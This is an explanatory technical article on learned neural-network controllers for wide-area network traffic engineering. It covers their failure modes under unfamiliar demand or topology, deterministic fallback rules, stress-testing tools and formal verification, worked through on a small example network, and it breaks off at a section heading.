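# Learned network routing with a deterministic fallback: why learned controllers are hard to verify and how advisory designs contain them

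## What does a learned routing controller do?

A computer network consists of routers joined by links, and each link can carry only so much data per second. Routing means choosing which links data takes from its source to its destination. In the wide-area networks (WANs) that join a cloud company's data centers, a central program makes many of these choices every few minutes. It collects data on how much traffic each site sends to every other site, then decides how to spread that traffic over the available paths. Engineers call this traffic engineering. The program has traditionally followed an explicit rule or solved an optimization problem. Over the past decade, researchers have tried having a trained model, usually a neural network, make the decisions instead. A learned controller is a control program whose decisions come from such a model.

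Learned routing controllers are attractive because they are fast and, on some traffic, find better routes. But a neural network computes its decisions from thousands or millions of fitted numbers, so it is hard to predict what it will do with traffic unlike anything in its training data. This is why people are interested in keeping a simple, predictable rule as a backstop.

### Links, demands and split ratios

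The capacity of a link is the most traffic it can carry. A path, often called a tunnel, is a chain of links from a source to a destination. Operators usually fix a handful of paths for each pair of sites in advance. A demand matrix is a table of how much traffic each source sends to each destination in one interval, typically a few minutes. A split ratio is the fraction of one demand that travels over one of its paths, so the split ratios for each demand add up to 1. A traffic-engineering controller mainly chooses these ratios.

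To find the load on a link, take every path that runs over it, multiply the demand behind that path by the path's split ratio, and add up the results. With $D_{st}$ for the demand from source $s$ to destination $t$, $P_{st}$ for the set of paths between them and $x_p$ for the split ratio of path $p$, the load on link $e$ is

$$f_e=\sum_{s,t}\;\sum_{p\in P_{st},\;p\ni e} D_{st}\,x_p .$$

Dividing by the link's capacity $c_e$ gives its utilization, and the maximum link utilization (MLU) is the figure for the most heavily used link:

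$$\mathrm{MLU}=\max_e \frac{f_e}{c_e}.$$

At an MLU of 0.6, the busiest link is 60 percent full. Above 1, a link is overloaded, and routers have to delay or drop packets. Operators want a low MLU because it leaves spare capacity to handle failures and surges. It also saves them money, since *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (Perry, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) notes that operators typically buy more capacity once the MLU passes some threshold.

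A small network can show most of what follows. Site A has 9 units of traffic to send to site B. A can use path 1, with capacity 10, or path 2, with capacity 5. A third site, C, may also send traffic to B over path 2, but is currently sending none.

| A's split | Load on path 1 | Load on path 2 | MLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on path 1 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0.9 |
| Half and half | 4.5 of 10 | 4.5 of 5 | 0.9 |
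| Two thirds on path 1 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |

No split can beat 0.6, since the two paths together hold 15 units and 9/15 is 0.6.

### Routing without a trained model

Engineers call the older methods deterministic, meaning that they follow an explicit procedure whose result a person can check. The word is a little loose, because a trained neural network also usually returns the same output for the same input.

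Shortest-path routing gives every link a weight and sends all traffic over the path with the smallest total weight, which in the example is path 1. It needs no information about demand. Each router can compute the path from a map of the network and recompute it after a failure. The drawback is that the choice doesn't depend on load. If A had 12 units to send, they would all still take path 1, and the MLU would be 1.2.

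Equal-cost multipath extends this approach slightly by dividing traffic evenly among paths that tie for shortest. If the operator sets the weights so that paths 1 and 2 tie, A gets the half-and-half split. This works well where parallel paths have equal capacity, as they often do inside a data center with a regular layout, but less well here, because path 2 has half the capacity of path 1.

Linear programming does take demand into account. Once the demand matrix is fixed, the load on every link is a weighted sum of the split ratios, so finding the lowest MLU has a linear objective and linear constraints, and good solvers exist for such problems. In *Geminet*'s formulation (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the solver looks for the smallest number $m$ such that no link carries more than $m$ times its capacity, while the split ratios of each demand add up to 1 and none is negative. If $x$ is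 the share on path 1, the example is to minimize $m$ subject to $9x\le 10m$ and $9(1-x)\le 5m$, which gives $x=2/3$ and $m=0.6$.

That answer is optimal for the input matrix, but the controller has to set the split ratios before the traffic arrives, so the matrix is usually a forecast, which can be very inaccurate. On Microsoft's WAN, Perry and colleagues saw customer-facing demands stay at more than 100 times their average for extended periods.

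The paper also gives an example in which the best forecast leads to the wrong routes. Two sources send to one destination. Each has a direct link of capacity 1 and a detour, and the two detours share a last link, also of capacity 1. In each interval a coin toss decides which source sends 5/3 units, and the other sends 5/6. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 5/4 for each source, and the linear program for that forecast puts two thirds of each demand on its direct link. But neither source ever sends 5/4, and the busier one puts 10/9 units on its direct link, which has capacity 1. Sending 60 percent of each demand directly would have kept every link within capacity for either outcome of the toss.

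Solving time is the other limit. Perry and colleagues' solver took 0.02 seconds on a network of 11 nodes and about a second on Microsoft's WAN, which has on the order of a hundred. In *TEAL*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2022) report that a solver took more than 585 seconds on a network of 754 nodes, well beyond their five-minute interval, and up to 5.5 hours on one of 1,739. While the solver runs, traffic keeps following the old routes.

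Demand-oblivious routing needs neither a forecast nor repeated solving. It computes one fixed set of split ratios that limits the worst case over all possible demand matrices. Guarding against the worst case makes it perform less well on ordinary traffic, and in Perry and colleagues' tests it did passably on only one of four networks.

### Learning split ratios from past traffic

In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more likely. *A Machine Learning Approach to Routing* (Valadarsky, Schapira and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to routing. The state (what the program observes) is the recent history of demand matrices and routes. The action is a routing configuration for the next interval. The reward is the negative of the MLU divided by the lowest MLU achievable on the traffic that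 then arrives. In the example network, an even split would give a reward of −0.9/0.6, or −1.5, and sending two thirds of the traffic on path 1 would give −1, the maximum.

Their first version had the neural network output every router's split ratios. It learned very little, and after 700 rounds of training on a network of 12 nodes and 32 links, its routes were still more than nine times worse than the optimum. The second version reduced the output from 384 numbers to 32, one weight per link. A function called softmin then turned the weights into split ratios by giving each next hop at distance $d$ from the destination a share proportional to $e^{-\gamma d}$, with $\gamma$ set to 2. Under that rule, path 1 would carry two thirds of A's traffic if it were shorter than path 2 by about 0.35. This version came close to oblivious routing on one kind of synthetic traffic and clearly beat it on another.

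Perry and colleagues later ran the approach on recorded traffic and found its routes extremely poor, even on Abilene, a research network with 11 nodes. Michael Schapira and Aviv Tamar worked on both projects, so the criticism came partly from the approach's own developers.

Perry and colleagues built DOTE (Direct Optimization for Traffic Engineering) in its place, without reinforcement learning. Trial and error makes sense when nobody can write down how actions produce results, but here the MLU formula is known. DOTE's neural network takes in the 12 most recent demand matrices and outputs split ratios for the next interval, without producing a demand forecast. During training, the software computes the MLU those ratios would have produced on the traffic that actually came next. It then calculates how a small change in each of the neural network's weights would have altered that MLU, and adjusts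 the weights to lower it. This process repeats over tens of thousands of recorded intervals.

The method works because the MLU is convex, so it has no local minimum worse than the global one where the search could get stuck. In the example, the MLU is the larger of $0.9x$ and $1.8(1-x)$. At an even split, the second term is larger and falls as $x$ grows, so a training step moves traffic toward path 1. When $x$ exceeds two thirds, the first term is larger and a training step moves traffic away from path 1. Perry and colleagues show that the MLU is convex for any network and any choice of paths.

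They prove from this that an idealized version of the training reaches the best possible policy, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any mapping from traffic history to routes. A real neural network trained on a few months of data meets those conditions only approximately. The proof also assumes that each traffic history is as likely in operation as it was in the training data. The training distribution is the range and frequency of conditions in that data. Conditions unlike it are out of distribution, and the theorem does not cover them.

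DOTE was trained on the first three quarters of each traffic record and tested on the last quarter. Its MLU was close to that of a hypothetical controller with perfect foresight. It was up to 25 percent better than the other methods at the median and 170 percent better at the 99th percentile, where the bad intervals are. Its advantage depended on the traffic. On Abilene, and on traffic solely between Microsoft's data centers, demand was regular enough that forecasting it and then solving a linear program also worked well.

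Perry and colleagues say their learned controller is one to two orders of magnitude faster than linear programming. Their timings support this on Abilene, where it is 40 times faster. On the full Microsoft network, where an operator would have the most use for the speedup, it falls short of the claim and is only 5 times faster (0.2 seconds against 1 second).

### Learning to imitate the solver

Teal, a system by Xu and colleagues, takes the demand matrix as given and is designed to compute an allocation close to the solver's in about a second. Its main objective is to maximize the total traffic delivered, although Xu and colleagues also tested it on minimizing MLU.

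Teal starts with a graph neural network, a model that works on nodes and their connections. Each link and each path is a node, and each link is connected to the paths that use it. A link's node starts with the link's capacity, and a path's node starts with the demand the path serves. Over six rounds, connected nodes exchange and update short lists of numbers, until each path's list reflects the amount of competition for its links. A second, very small neural network then takes the lists for one demand's four paths and outputs four split ratios. The same small network serves every demand, and a graphics processor runs these calculations in parallel.

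A controller that routes each demand separately could send them all over the same seemingly good link. To counter this, Xu and colleagues train their controller with multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each demand is a separate agent, but the reward depends on the total traffic the network delivers.

Even so, a neural network doesn't inherently enforce capacity limits. It might assign 6 of A's 9 units to path 2, which holds 5. Teal therefore runs two to five rounds of a classical optimization algorithm, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), on the result to shift traffic and reduce such overloads. A few rounds are enough because the neural network supplies a good starting point, whereas ADMM would need far too many rounds from a random start.

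On the 1,739-node map, Teal took 0.97 seconds on average, which was 197 to 625 times faster than three other acceleration schemes. It also delivered 6 to 32 percent more of the demand than they did. The speed comparison excludes the full linear program, which took hours and ran into memory errors.

The results on the other maps favor Teal less. At 754 nodes, Teal delivered 90.6 percent of demand and the full linear program delivered 87.2 percent, because the solver overran its interval and left stale routes in place. But a crude shortcut, which solves for only the largest tenth of demands and sends the rest by shortest path, delivered slightly more than Teal. Xu and colleagues report that it took about 26 seconds, well within the five-minute interval. On a 158-node network, the full linear program finished in under a second and delivered 96.2 percent of demand, compared with Teal's 92.6 percent.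 The case for Teal therefore depends on very large networks, and the largest map tested was derived from the structure of the public internet, with Microsoft traffic randomly reassigned to it.

### When the network itself changes

Both DOTE and Teal train for one network. DOTE's model maps a fixed list of demands to a fixed list of split ratios, and it does not represent links or capacities. Suppose it has learned to output two thirds and one third for A, and an update to the path list then swaps the order of the two paths. The same output now puts 6 units on path 2, and the MLU rises from 0.6 to 1.2. Teal does represent links and capacities, but it also depends on the order of the paths in its input.

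Networks change routinely. *Transferable Neural WAN TE for Changing Topologies* (AlQiam, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tracks a large private WAN over several weeks, during which nodes and links came and went, capacities varied as parts of links failed, and the operator recomputed paths. The paper's system, HARP, is designed to handle topologies (layouts of nodes and links) that were absent from its training data.

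One design makes the controller's output independent of how the network's parts are labeled or ordered. A graph neural network computes a description of each link from its capacity and surroundings, and a second module combines the descriptions of a path's links in a way that doesn't depend on their order. A third module makes an initial estimate of the path's split ratio, using the same weights for every path.

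The other is a module that repeatedly corrects the guess, as an optimization algorithm improves a candidate solution. At each step it uses the current MLU, the demand and the state of the path's most heavily used link to calculate an adjustment. Because HARP reuses these few modules everywhere, its version for the private WAN had about 21,000 adjustable parameters, compared with a million for DOTE.

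On that network, HARP's MLU was at most 11 percent above the optimum in 98 percent of snapshots, even though the test layouts differed noticeably from those in training. On the 754-node map, it ran more than ten times faster than Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver. Its median MLU was also 5 to 10 percent lower than Gurobi's when both worked from forecast demands. HARP can outperform an exact solver in this case because Gurobi's routes are optimal only for the forecast, while HARP can learn from past errors which routes still perform well when the forecast is somewhat wrong.

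HARP's weakness is that it needs a lot of memory to train. Liu and colleagues could not train it on the 754-node map with their standard settings on a graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Their own system, Geminet, keeps HARP's repeated correction but discards most of the rest of its design.

Geminet gives each link a congestion score, known in linear programming as a dual variable. It adds up the scores of the links on each path, and softmin converts the totals into split ratios, so that paths with lower totals receive more traffic. A small neural network processes one link at a time. It takes the link's traffic, the link's capacity and the current MLU as inputs, and outputs a change in the link's score. If the example starts with traffic split evenly, path 2 is at 0.9 utilization and path 1 is at 0.45. The update should raise the score on path 2, which moves traffic to path 1. Geminet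 repeats this cycle a fixed number of times. The same neural network can be used on any network layout because the layout isn't one of its inputs. Geminet also has much less to store because there are far fewer links than paths.

On a version of the European research network GEANT that changed over time, Geminet's MLU averaged 1.12 times the optimum and HARP's averaged 1.14 times. On the 754-node map, Geminet trained in under 10 gigabytes of memory, reached a given quality 18 times faster than HARP and computed routes 2.3 times faster. It was still slower than DOTE or Teal, which don't need repeated corrections. Liu and colleagues don't prove that the price updates converge, and say this is hard to prove because the learned step is a black box. They rely on runs in which the MLU fell and then leveled off.

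### Use in real networks

There seems to be no public report of an operator steering live traffic with DOTE, Teal, HARP or Geminet, though operators do not publish everything they run. Companies with large networks have taken an interest, since Microsoft researchers worked on DOTE and Teal and Meta researchers worked on HARP. But the results above come from recorded or synthetic traffic. *Learning to Flow (Between Datacenters)*, which restated the DOTE approach in *Communications of the ACM* in April 2026, also bases its case on data and experiments. In recorded traffic, unlike live traffic, the next demand matrix is the same whatever the controller does.

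Learned controllers have not changed standard practice. In *Near-optimal Online Traffic Engineering*, Ghavidel, Namyar and colleagues (2026) describe most deployed WAN systems as central controllers that periodically collect demands and run an optimization or a heuristic. Liu and colleagues call the learned schemes before their own impractical because of topology changes and computing cost. In *Traffic Engineering in Large-scale Networks with Generalizable Graph Neural Networks*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) also list poor generalization as an obstacle to practical use.

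Liu and colleagues also report that when a network's layout changes, the inputs and outputs of a model such as DOTE no longer match it, and the operator has to go back to a slower solver until the model is retrained. A fallback rule plans for such gaps in advance. It is a simple deterministic method, such as shortest-path routing, that takes over whenever the system does not use the model's output. In the example network, with C silent, falling back to path 1 would raise the MLU from 0.6 to 0.9, which leaves less spare capacity but does not overload any link.

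## Why do adaptive and learned routers fail in unfamiliar conditions?

Routing can fail in unfamiliar conditions even without machine learning. An early example was the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. From May 1979, each of its routers measured the delay on its outgoing links, averaged it over ten seconds and sent the result to every other router if it had changed significantly. Every router then computed shortest paths using the latest delays as link costs, so that traffic would avoid slow links.

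Routing by measured delay worked well in light and moderate traffic and badly in heavy traffic. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) traces the problem to the assumption that the delay a router has just measured is a good predictor of the delay after all the routers have reacted to it.

That is nearly true in light traffic, when most of a packet's delay comes from the speed and length of the line, which routing doesn't affect. In heavy traffic, most of the delay comes from waiting in a queue. In the simple queueing model that Khanna and Zinky use, delay on a link with utilization $u$ is $1/(1-u)$ times the delay on an idle one, so a link that is 75 percent full has four times the delay. The length of the queue depends on how much traffic the routers send over the link, and they will change that amount in response to the delay report.

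### How two links can oscillate

Suppose a north link and a south link join two regions of a network. Each link can carry 10 units of traffic, and 12 units need to cross. Most routes happen to use the north link at first.

| Interval | North link | South link | Delay reports | What the routers do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 10 | 0 of 10 | North high, south low | Move traffic south |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 12 of 10 | North low, south high | Move traffic north |
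| 3 | 12 of 10 | 0 of 10 | North high, south low | Move traffic south |

Six units on each link would leave both 60 percent full. Instead, until traffic falls, one link is always overloaded and the other is empty. Each router's calculation is correct for the delays it received, but the routers all act on the same report at once, which immediately makes the report out of date.

Khanna and Zinky blame three features of the design. First, the range of possible delays was too wide. A busy line could look 20 times worse than an idle one of the same speed, and a busy slow line could look 127 times worse than an idle fast one, enough to drive away all its traffic. Second, nothing limited how far a link's reported delay could jump between updates. Third, the routers processed updates immediately, so they all changed routes together.

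Khanna and Zinky changed the reported cost, but routers still reacted to new costs simultaneously. An ARPANET packet carried only its destination, and each router chose the next link for itself. If routers had adopted new costs at different times, their routes could have disagreed and packets could have looped. Staggering the updates safely would have meant redesigning how the network forwarded packets.

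### The revised metric

The new metric went into service in July 1987. Routers still measured delay, but they converted it into an estimate of the link's utilization and averaged that with the previous average, weighting both equally. They then used a linear formula to convert the result into a link cost, and limited both the cost and how fast it could change.

A 56-kilobit-per-second line on land had a routing cost of 30 units, or one hop, when idle and at most 90 units, or three hops, when saturated. Traffic would therefore go at most two hops out of its way to avoid a saturated line. The cost stayed at its minimum until the line was half full. It could change by a little more than half a hop between updates, so a line needed about four updates to go from its lowest cost to its highest. A line that had just come into service started at its highest cost, which let it take on traffic gradually.

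The three-hop ceiling matters because, in Khanna and Zinky's model of the ARPANET's layout and peak-hour traffic, a link lost all its routes, on average, once its cost reached four hops. The old metric reached four hops at 75 percent utilization and would have driven away more than 90 percent of the link's traffic. At the same utilization, the new metric gave a cost of two hops, and the link would have lost less than 30 percent. Routes with only slightly longer alternatives left first, and the rest stayed.

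The new metric limited the size of oscillations but didn't eliminate them. It worked best when traffic consisted of many small flows. If every router in the north-south example had two equally long paths, a tiny difference in cost could still move all their traffic, because each router sent everything for a destination over a single path. Unlike the old metric, the new one didn't guarantee the path with the least delay.

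Khanna and Zinky compared peak hours on a live network in May 1987, before the new metric, with peak hours in August, after it. Average round-trip delay fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, although traffic had grown by 13 percent. Packet losses from congestion also dropped sharply. Some of the improvement came from the shortest available paths between communicating sites, which were 18 percent shorter in August. Khanna and Zinky attribute most of the gain to the new metric, partly because packets also followed the shortest available path more closely than before.

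The repair limited how much damage a misleading delay measurement could do, but it did not make the measurement a better predictor. Khanna and Zinky call the revised metric a safety net for bad network designs and unexpected traffic.

### What training on the average leaves out

A learned controller relies on a similar assumption, that operating conditions will resemble its training data. This assumption can fail when demand changes, as when a site starts sending traffic it never sent before, or when the network changes, as when a link loses part of its capacity. It can also fail because the controller's own routes may alter the conditions it measures next, as happened on the ARPANET.

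Training does little to prepare a controller for rare cases, because the usual training objective is an average. DOTE, the system that maps the last 12 demand matrices directly to split ratios, adjusts its weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MLU}(\pi_\theta(D_{t-1},\dots,D_{t-12}),\,D_t)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the neural network, $D_t$ is the demand matrix that actually arrives, and the average runs over the training data.

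Suppose a controller's MLU is 2 percent above the optimum in ordinary intervals and six times the optimum in one interval out of 10,000. Its average ratio to the optimum is then 1.0205, compared with 1.02 without the bad interval. A change to the weights that improved ordinary intervals by a tenth of a percent would lower the average by about twice as much as eliminating the bad interval.

The rare interval may not be in the data. The GEANT record that Perry and colleagues used covers four months at 15-minute intervals, or roughly 11,500 demand matrices, three quarters of them for training. A situation that arises once in 10,000 intervals would probably appear in that record once or not at all, and if it is absent, the average does not reflect it.

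Demands that are always zero in training are a particular problem. A plain neural network like DOTE's multiplies each input by a set of weights, and each training step adjusts those weights in proportion to the input. If the input is always zero, the adjustment is zero, and the weights keep their random starting values. When the demand appears, those untrained weights affect the routes. Such demands are not unusual, since Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering*, found that 40 percent of nodes sent no traffic in the wide-area network data they analyzed.

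### When a silent site starts to send

In the small example network, a controller trained while C was sending no traffic learns to put two thirds of A's 9 units on path 1. C then starts sending 3 units over path 2, the only path C can use.

| Routing of A's traffic | Load on path 1 | Load on path 2 | MLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained split: two thirds on path 1 | 6 of 10 | 3 from A and 3 from C, of 5 | 1.2 |
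| Shortest path: everything on path 1 | 9 of 10 | 3 from C, of 5 | 0.9 |
| Optimum: eight ninths on path 1 | 8 of 10 | 1 from A and 3 from C, of 5 | 0.8 |

The trained split overloads path 2 by 20 percent, even though the two paths together have room for all the traffic. The shortest-path rule was clearly worse while C sent no traffic, but it is now close to the best possible, only because it never used path 2.

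In the first interval after C starts, a linear program whose forecast includes no traffic from C would also choose the two-thirds split, so the poor result there isn't really due to learning. Once the forecast includes C's 3 units, the linear program finds the optimum of 0.8. The learned controller also receives C's traffic as input, but nothing in its training determines how it will respond. It might keep the old split, as the table assumes, or choose a better or worse one.

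### When links fail or shrink

DOTE has no input for link capacities, so it relies on a separate rule when a link fails. Each source drops its failed paths and divides the traffic among the remaining ones in the same proportions as before. For example, if a source splits its traffic 60, 30 and 10 percent over three paths and the first fails, it sends 75 and 25 percent over the other two.

Perry and colleagues tested this on Microsoft's WAN in 1,700 failure cases, each disabling up to 20 randomly chosen links. DOTE with the redistribution rule did better than linear programming with forecast demands, even when the linear program was given the links that would fail in advance. They conclude that errors in the demand forecast did more harm than the link failures.

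That is good evidence about links that fail completely, but a partial failure can be harder to handle. If path 2 in the example goes down while C sends no traffic, A moves everything to path 1 and the MLU is 0.9, the best possible. If path 2 instead only loses capacity, falling from 5 units to 2, the redistribution rule does nothing because the path still works. The trained split keeps sending 3 units over it, for an MLU of 1.5, whereas the best achievable is 0.75 and shortest-path routing still gives 0.9.

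Systems such as HARP and Geminet avoid this problem by taking capacities as inputs, but they still depend on having learned the right response to the capacities they encounter. Perry and colleagues suggest including random link failures in DOTE's training as another remedy, but they leave this to future work.

### When controllers change their own conditions

In both Perry and colleagues' mathematical model and the recorded traffic they used for testing, the controller's routes do not affect the next demand matrix.

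Live traffic does react to routing, because most internet senders slow down when their packets are lost. If the trained split overloads path 2, senders at A and C will back off, and the next demand matrix will show less traffic than users wanted to send. The controller's input will then omit part of the overload, even though the routes that caused it are still in place. DOTE's published tests cannot show how much this would matter.

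Central control removes one cause of the ARPANET's oscillation, because routers no longer independently move traffic onto the same uncrowded link. Perry and colleagues say operators chose central control over faster, distributed feedback partly because it is simpler and easier to deploy.

Some large cloud companies have since moved partway back from centralized control. A fault in a single central controller can take down a whole worldwide network, so they divide the network into slices and give each slice its own controller. Each controller independently measures demand and computes routes for the whole network, but it sets routes only within its slice. This works if all the controllers compute the same routes.

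Controllers that manage different slices of a network often disagree about demand. In the commercial network that Devraj and colleagues studied, controllers' demand estimates for the same moment differed by more than 10 percent for a quarter of all pairs of sites. In one of their examples, 150 gigabits per second have to cross the network over two routes. One controller assigns 100 to the first route and 50 to the second, while the other does the reverse. Where their slices meet, a router receives 100 on a route for which its own controller planned only 50. Devraj and colleagues found that such disagreements could overload links by as much as 30 percent.

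These controllers don't use learning either. They solve linear programs, and a linear program's solution can jump when its input barely changes. Suppose 9 units of traffic can travel over either of two paths, each with capacity 10, and the goal is to deliver as much traffic as possible. Sending all 9 units over either path is optimal, so two controllers with nearly identical estimates can choose opposite paths.

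Devraj and colleagues' system, Symphony, makes the answer more stable by adding a penalty to the objective. When the goal is a low MLU, it minimizes

$$\mathrm{MLU}+\lambda\sum_e u_e^2,$$

where $u_e$ is the utilization of link $e$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring makes one heavily loaded link cost more than two moderately loaded ones, so in the two-path case the best answer becomes 4.5 units on each path. Small differences in demand then produce small differences in routes. When the goal was to maximize total traffic, the worst excess over link capacity was 14 times smaller than with a deployed decentralized design, in simulations using cloud-network data. As with the 1987 metric, the improvement comes from making routes respond less sharply to measurements that may be wrong.

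### Tests on changed demand

Learned routers seem able to handle gradual change. Perry and colleagues left DOTE unchanged for four weeks after training and measured how far its MLU was from the optimum. The table gives the average gap for each week, with eight shortest paths available to each demand.

| Network | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
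| GEANT | 1.4% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 3.1% |

When the goal was to maximize total traffic, the gap on Abilene grew faster, from 1.6 to 6.2 percent. Perry and colleagues suggest that retraining once a month could be enough, and training takes less than a day. But weekly averages can hide brief failures. If the MLU on GEANT were twice the optimum for an hour, that week's figure would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points.

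Devraj and colleagues looked for larger changes. They took 300 consecutive demand matrices from the first quarter of a private WAN's record, varied them slightly for each slice, and trained a separate copy of DOTE on each slice's matrices. They then tested DOTE on 100 later matrices, chosen either at random or by taking those farthest from the training data in Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries).

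DOTE and Symphony did about equally well at keeping the MLU low on the random sample, but DOTE did worse on the distant matrices. When the goal was to maximize traffic delivered without congestion, Symphony did better even on the random sample.

The result is consistent with the concern about unfamiliar demand, but the comparison put DOTE at a disadvantage. DOTE was trained on 300 original matrices, while its developers had used tens of thousands. It was also tested in a decentralized network, which Symphony was designed for but DOTE wasn't. The test doesn't show how a DOTE model trained on months of data would perform on demands equally far from its training data.

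Distance is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because the effect of a change depends on which demand changed. In the example network, suppose A's demand rises from 9 to 12 while C sends nothing. The new demand matrix is 3 units away from the old one, and the trained split gives an MLU of 0.8, which is optimal. If A stays at 9 and C starts sending 3 units instead, the distance is again 3 and the total traffic is again 12. The optimal MLU is still 0.8, but the trained split now gives 1.2.

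### Random noise and deliberate search

Perry and colleagues also tested DOTE on noisy traffic, multiplying each demand in the test data by its own random factor from a range around 1. On GEANT, DOTE's average gap from the optimum was 2 percent when the factors varied by up to 10 percent, 2.9 percent for up to 25 percent, and 3.8 percent for up to 35 percent.

At the strongest noise level, the gap was only 0.01 percent in the median interval, but it was 13 percent at the 90th percentile and 28 percent at the 99th. On two larger networks, the gap was at most 1.4 percent even at the 99th percentile, but the traffic was synthetic, and Perry and colleagues say it lacks the complexity of real traffic.

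*End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that searches for inputs on which a system containing a neural network performs badly. Unlike some earlier tools, it doesn't require the operator to model every component exactly, and it is more efficient than searching without using information about the system's internals. On a state-of-the-art learned traffic-engineering system, the tool found cases in which performance was six times worse than the optimum, far worse than anything the system's developers had found.

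A gap of a few percent and a factor of six can both be accurate because the tests measure different things. The noise test estimates performance when many demands are slightly off at random, while the search looks for the worst case.

Independent errors tend to cancel. Suppose a link carries 25 equal demands, and each one varies at random by up to 35 percent. The total load typically changes by only about 4 percent. The chance that all 25 demands rise by more than a quarter at once is about one in $10^{21}$. No realistic number of random trials would produce that case, but a search can construct it directly.

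The noise test also changes each demand by at most 35 percent, so larger changes remain untested. If the routes stay the same, changes within that range can raise any link's load by at most 35 percent and lower the best achievable MLU by at most 35 percent. The ratio of the controller's MLU to the optimum can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1.35/0.65, or about 2.1.

Multiplying demands by a noise factor cannot make a silent source start sending, because zero times any factor is still zero. In the example network, the noise test would vary A's demand and leave C silent. The two-thirds split is optimal for any amount of traffic from A when C sends nothing, so the controller would pass with a gap of 0 percent at every noise level. The test would never include the case in which C sends 3 units and path 2 overloads.

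A search would find it quickly. Each extra unit from C adds 0.2 to the MLU under the trained split but only about 0.07 to the optimum, because an optimal controller would shift some of A's traffic to path 1. The search therefore keeps raising C's demand. At 3 units, the trained split's MLU is 1.5 times the optimum. At 4.5 units, its MLU is 1.5 and the optimum is 0.9, a ratio of 1.67. Beyond that point the ratio falls, since an optimal controller would already have moved all of A's traffic to path 1. The trained split therefore does worst at 4.5 units, where the shortest-path rule is optimal.

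Neural networks are well suited to this kind of search because the calculations used to adjust the weights during training can also show how to change the inputs to make the result worse. Outside routing, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses this information to estimate how often neural-network classifiers fail. The paper notes that such networks tolerate random disturbances to some extent, but that this isn't enough when people need an accurate probability of failure.

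An operator would want that probability for routing too, and neither type of test supplies it. The factor of six shows that damaging demands exist, but not whether they would arise once a year or practically never. The ratio alone also doesn't show whether any link would be overloaded. If it refers to MLU, six times the optimum could mean 0.6 on a nearly empty network where the best possible figure is 0.1, but it would mean an overloaded link whenever the optimum is above about 0.17.

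Even if a failure is rare in ordinary traffic, an attacker may be able to cause it deliberately. *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) presents concrete attacks that use crafted inputs to mislead several data-driven network systems. In the example network, anyone who can send enough traffic from C can overload path 2 for as long as the controller keeps its trained split.

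Deliberate search is useful against simple heuristics as well as learned controllers. MetaOpt, a Microsoft research tool, helps operators find out how far such heuristics can fall short of the optimum. With either kind of system, a longer search might find a worse case than any found so far. To rule that out, an operator would need a proof that covers every demand matrix in a stated range.

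## What can formal verification prove about a learned controller?

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For a learned controller, the property usually has the form "if the inputs lie in this range, the output lies in that range". A program called a verifier searches the input range for a counterexample, which is an input that makes the neural network violate the property. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, the property holds for the whole range, including untested inputs.

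Researchers have applied formal verification to small neural networks that control video streaming, congestion, radio capacity and job scheduling. None of these neural networks controls routing, so the results are evidence from neighboring fields.

### How a neural network becomes a set of constraints

Most of these controllers use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs. If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs that total. Otherwise, it is off and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the neural network reduces to a linear formula. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ patterns, and a proof has to account for all of them.

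In 2021, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, used an encoding that lets a general-purpose solver do this. For a unit with inputs $x$, weights $a$ and constant $b$, the output $y$ has to satisfy

$$y-s=a\cdot x+b,\qquad y\ge 0,\; s\ge 0,\qquad z=1\Rightarrow s=0,\qquad z=0\Rightarrow y=0 .$$

When the unit is on, $z$ is 1, $s$ is zero and $y$ equals the weighted sum. When it is off, $z$ is 0, $y$ is zero and $s$ equals the absolute value of the negative weighted sum. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables, here the $z$'s, must be whole numbers.

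The example network is small enough to solve by hand. Site A sends 9 units to B, and C can send to B only over path 2, which has capacity 5. Suppose a tiny neural network observes C's traffic $c$ and decides how many of A's units, $t$, go over path 2:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,3-c),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,c-2),\qquad t=h_1+\tfrac12 h_2 .$$

When C sends nothing, $t$ is 3, the two-thirds split from before. As C's traffic grows, the controller's first unit correctly moves A's traffic off path 2, but the second unit is flawed and puts some of it back. The property to prove is that path 2 never carries more than 5 units of traffic, so $t+c\le 5$ for every $c$ from 0 to 4. Each of the controller's two units can be on or off, which gives four cases to check.

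| First unit | Second unit | C's traffic | Load on path 2 | Highest load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 2 | $3$ | 3 |
| On | On | 2 to 3 | $2+c/2$ | 3.5 |
| Off | On | 3 to 4 | $1.5c-1$ | 5 |
| Off | Off | Impossible | | |

The load in each case is a linear function of $c$, so its highest value is at one end of the range. The load never exceeds 5 units, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of $c$ between 0 and 4. The property fails if C can send up to 5 units. At $c=5$, path 2 carries 6.5 units, 30 percent over its capacity, even though sending all of A's traffic over path 1 would have kept both paths within capacity.

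### Why larger proofs take so long

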